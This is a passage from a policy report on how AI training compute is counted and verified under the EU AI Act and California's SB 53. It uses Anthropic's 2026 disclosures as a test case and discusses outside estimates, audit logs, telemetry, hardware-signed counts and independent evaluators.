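The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use formal powers that would allow it to question a compute figure. Under Article 91 it can request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation should already contain a figure, because Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computational resources used for training. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, has a standard form for this documentation. The AI Office can therefore ask about a model that is supposedly below the threshold, whereas under SB 53 a California developer in that position does not have to publish anything.

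The compute figure in a model's documentation may not show whether the model crosses the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute more narrowly than it does for the threshold, as the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The developer in the borderline example could document 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on that definition, even though its total for the threshold is 1.05 × 10^25 if its practice text was private. The AI Office would have to ask about synthetic data to find the difference.

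If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and whatever access the provider's own employees have. An evaluator could use the weights to confirm the number of parameters, one of the two inputs to the operation count, but the weights do not record the other, the number of training tokens. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention training logs or the cluster on which the developer trained the model. The Commission would probably depend on the provider's own records for the token count or the chip-hours.

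The European Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, as well as for breaking the rules themselves (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU or order its recall. These penalties give providers a much stronger incentive to count honestly than anything in the American rules, though a fine deters only if someone is likely to discover the error.

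Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not already in informal contact with the Office. A Commission spokesperson described two strands, one on safety and security and the other mainly on copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes that the Office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. That check requires at least a rough compute estimate.

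The Office is likely to use its stronger powers sparingly. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* puts technical dialogue with companies first and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. The Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request.

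### How many models are covered, and whether the number will change

Outsiders can only estimate how many models are above 10^25. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed ones. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they came from 12 developers and that the count was as of June 2025. Where developers had published too little for an operation or hardware count, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores, which makes the count less reliable. The count is also out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, and that list should be a better guide.

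If the forecast is roughly right, the presumption will apply to many models that are far from the most advanced. The Commission could then accept more objections from providers or raise the threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without a new legislative process. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but Article 51 still contained the 10^25 figure in the consolidated text of 27 July.

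Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold only if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that they are not a fixed level. A threshold that follows this definition should rise as the largest training runs grow, even though the arrival of a stronger model does not make existing ones less dangerous.

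Raising or lowering the EU threshold would not account for compute spent after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the threshold does not address inference, the compute used to run a finished model. Developers can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and choosing the best. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that with enough inference, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

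The EU rules count some inference toward a new model's total, including the forward passes another model uses to generate private text for its training, but not those used to generate the same text for a customer. The Commission could still designate a model that becomes highly capable through inference, but it would need evidence from testing, because the compute figure wouldn't include that inference.

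## Whether a compute report can be checked, with Anthropic's 2026 figures as the test

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how the company divides its compute between kinds of work, along with how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12% when counting only the research and development that AI carried out.

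Anthropic described these shares as conservative. It did not count work that helps both safety and capability as safety research, and it left out a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. It also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to overall effort.

Nobody can work out a model's training compute from these percentages, because they are shares of one week's use and a large training run lasts much longer.

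Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, came closer in December, when he stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method, so it is unclear whether he counted reinforcement learning or synthetic data, either of which can take a model over a threshold.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took around 10^27 operations. He based this on Anthropic's overall supply of compute and called it speculation. His guess is compatible with McCandlish's claim that most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26. If Anthropic had released five models, two could have taken 10^27 and the claim would still be true. McCandlish also may not have counted Mythos Preview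 as released, since Anthropic withheld it from the public when announcing it.

For the same reason, his statement can't be used to test the guess. It would be true whether Mythos Preview took 5 × 10^25 operations or 5 × 10^27. In the 2020 report's terms, it is not a verifiable claim, because outsiders can't test it. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks for the compute used to train each model, which would be more useful. The companies already know these figures and could publish them right away.

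### Arithmetic, completeness and attribution

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". This claim is plausible for a company's total capacity, because chips are expensive physical objects that companies buy or rent under contract. It is less obvious for the training compute of one model.

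If Anthropic did publish a total for Mythos, a checker would have to establish that the total follows from Anthropic's records (arithmetic), that the records cover all the compute Anthropic used (completeness), and that Anthropic assigned to Mythos all the compute that contributed to it (attribution).

Anyone can check the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3 with the operation count, but an outsider can't tell from the technical report whether DeepSeek had other chips running that it never mentioned. Whether to attribute the compute behind DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3 depends on the counting rule as well as the records.

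Even the documents that the EU's AI Office can demand come from the developer, so anyone checking whether a compute report is complete needs evidence from another source.

### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes one source of such evidence, estimates of the computing capacity available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The estimates cover the compute each developer uses, regardless of who owns the chips, because some developers rent most of the chips they use.

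Estimating one model's training compute from a company's capacity requires two more guesses, the share of capacity that went to the model and the utilisation. For example, if a developer is known to have had the equivalent of a million H800 chips for four months, those chips could have performed about 10^28 operations at their 16-bit peak speed. If the model took 10% to 50% of the capacity, at 20% to 60% utilisation, its training compute was between 2 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27. Middle guesses of 25% and 40% give 10^27, but the top of the range is fifteen times the bottom.

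Even an estimate this rough can be useful near a legal threshold, since the whole range is above 10^26. But this depends on the guess about the model's share of the capacity. If that share could be as low as 3%, the bottom of the range falls to 6 × 10^25, and the estimate no longer shows whether the model crossed the threshold.

Spending figures can rule out a compute total that a company couldn't have afforded. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold growth each year implies roughly $7 billion in 2025. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and rental price, 10^27 operations would cost $1.6 billion, a little under a quarter of that, and 10^26 would cost about 2%. Anthropic could therefore have afforded either before April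 2026, so the spending figures don't rule out either total.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company has also given investors a breakdown of its $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026. Most went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. This helps in estimating how much capacity was available for training. But research and development includes experiments and failed runs as well as finished models. If development takes roughly as large a share at Anthropic as it did for Ai2's Olmo 3, research spending is a poor guide to the compute used for any one model.

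On 4 December Anthropic published another kind of evidence, its pretraining loss over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss is a model's prediction error, and it falls as training compute rises. But it also falls when a developer finds better data or algorithms. An outsider can't separate these effects, so they can't work out a model's compute from its loss. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the curve doesn't show how much compute Anthropic used for that.

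Outside estimates are mainly a check on completeness, like the one the 2020 report described for auditors. They can't confirm the arithmetic behind a particular total, and they help little with attribution.

### Logs that an auditor can reconcile

An auditor with access to the company's records could narrow the range considerably. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland is interested in slowing AI development, and he argues that almost any limit on AI research would need such reports because a company could otherwise continue the restricted work on unmonitored compute.

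*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method in which the company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the chip-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets and references to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For a model that serves customers, it would record whether the text goes back into training.

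The company would then convert all the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. To address the mixed-hardware problem raised in 2020, Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. Next, the company would sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

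Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers, with no reuse in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with reuse in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The shares have to add up to the whole, so an auditor who knows how many chips the company has can look for a gap between the logged chip-hours and the available chip-hours. This allows a much better test of completeness than a report on one training run does. The test works only for chips the auditor knows about, and the auditor also has to confirm that the supposedly idle chips were idle.

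The logs would also help with attribution, because an auditor could follow the pointers from one job to the next and find, for example, which model wrote the practice text for another. A developer with such a database would have most of what it needs to calculate a model's total compute under the EU's rules. But the published disclosure would break down the whole company's compute without giving a total for any model.

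Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time, but if only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. An expert would still have to recognise the project from its description.

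They don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to misreport. With additional measures, they argue, the error could be limited to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to judge how a company divides its effort, but if it means 6% of the company's compute, it is large compared with the legal thresholds. A million H800s running at 40% utilisation perform about 1.25 × 10^28 operations in a year. Six per cent of that is 7.5 × 10^26, more than seven times the American threshold and 75 times the EU's. For a fleet of about 130,000 chips, the same percentage error would be roughly 10^26 operations, about the American threshold.

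The proposal is also very new. Larsen and Dean announced it in November 2026, saying they had published quickly because of the urgency and were not very confident in any given detail.

Sorting the jobs is the most debatable part. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify all work perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. But they reject the simplest robust rule, which is to count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety and for serving the public. Anthropic was similarly cautious in its September figures, where it did not count mixed work toward the safety share.

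The same caution could make attribution easier. A developer could add up all the compute that might belong to a model, including the doubtful cases. If even this total came to less than 10^26, an auditor could conclude that the model was below the threshold without settling the doubtful cases. The method would fail for models near the threshold, but auditors might be able to check many others with little effort.

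### Cloud records, telemetry and signed counts

Since the developer writes the logs, an auditor would want to compare them with records the developer doesn't control, such as cloud providers' bills for chip time. The auditor would need records from every provider the developer rents from. If the developer runs its own data centres, there is no provider to ask. Providers aren't always disinterested either. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it.

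Billing records can help an auditor check whether a report includes all the compute used, at least for rented chips. They are less useful for checking the calculated number of operations, because the auditor also needs the chips' utilisation to convert hours into operations.

Telemetry, meaning routine readings such as power draw and memory use, could add some evidence about what the chips were doing without revealing the model or its data. Pretraining keeps many chips busy together for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls, so software can be trained to tell the two apart. That would help an auditor find training runs missing from a developer's logs.

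Reinforcement learning is likely to be harder to recognise, because much of it is generating answers, which is also what a model does when it serves customers. A classifier tested only on pretraining and ordinary customer use could score very well and still miss a growing part of training.

High accuracy in such tests also depends on a cooperative operator and unaltered readings. An auditor can't assume either when a developer has a reason to mislead. Even when telemetry correctly identifies a training run, it doesn't show how many operations the run involved or which model they contributed to.

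A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would give each AI chip a second processor that monitors how the chip is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could keep a running count of operations, so an auditor would not have to guess at utilisation. It could also sign the count cryptographically, so the auditor could detect any later change.

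Signed counts would make the arithmetic much more secure, although they would not match a legal total exactly. The counts would include recomputation, which the EU's rules exclude, so the developer would have to subtract it and justify the amount. The auditor would also need a list of all the developer's chips, including older ones without the second processor. Because one chip may work on many models in a year, someone would still have to divide its operations among them.

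In 2025 Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report, co-authored *Verifying International Agreements on AI* with Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and Lennart Heim. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

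The approaches that rely on people don't require new chips. An engineer who schedules training runs may know that a report is incomplete, or that a developer left a large synthetic dataset out of a model's compute total, an omission no meter would detect. But California's whistleblower protection may not cover that engineer.

### The cost in confidentiality

These checks require a developer to show somebody information it would prefer to keep secret. Detailed logs include code and datasets. Even with only a single compute total, competitors can compare it with the model's benchmark scores to judge how efficient the developer's methods are.

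Independent evaluators are the usual answer because they can examine the records privately and publish only their findings. Anthropic says in its September post that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measurements such as the compute shares. IT之家 reports that Anthropic still regards these measurements as prototypes, and that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification.

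METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how a check of a compute report might go. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published account. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

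METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether important findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't check that judgement.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in its assessment. If the summary is right, an outsider who had seen internal data told the public something about Anthropic's training compute without disclosing any totals. But METR was studying the pace of research, and a finding about growth can't replace an audit of whether the records were complete.

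For a compute threshold, an evaluator could reveal even less, stating only whether each model was above or below 10^26 under a named counting rule and how it had checked the records. Competitors would learn very little, and the public could find out whether McCandlish was right about most of the year's models.

If Anthropic has notified the European Commission of its 2026 models, the Commission could already do part of this by comparing the totals in those notifications with McCandlish's statement. Both would have come from Anthropic, however.
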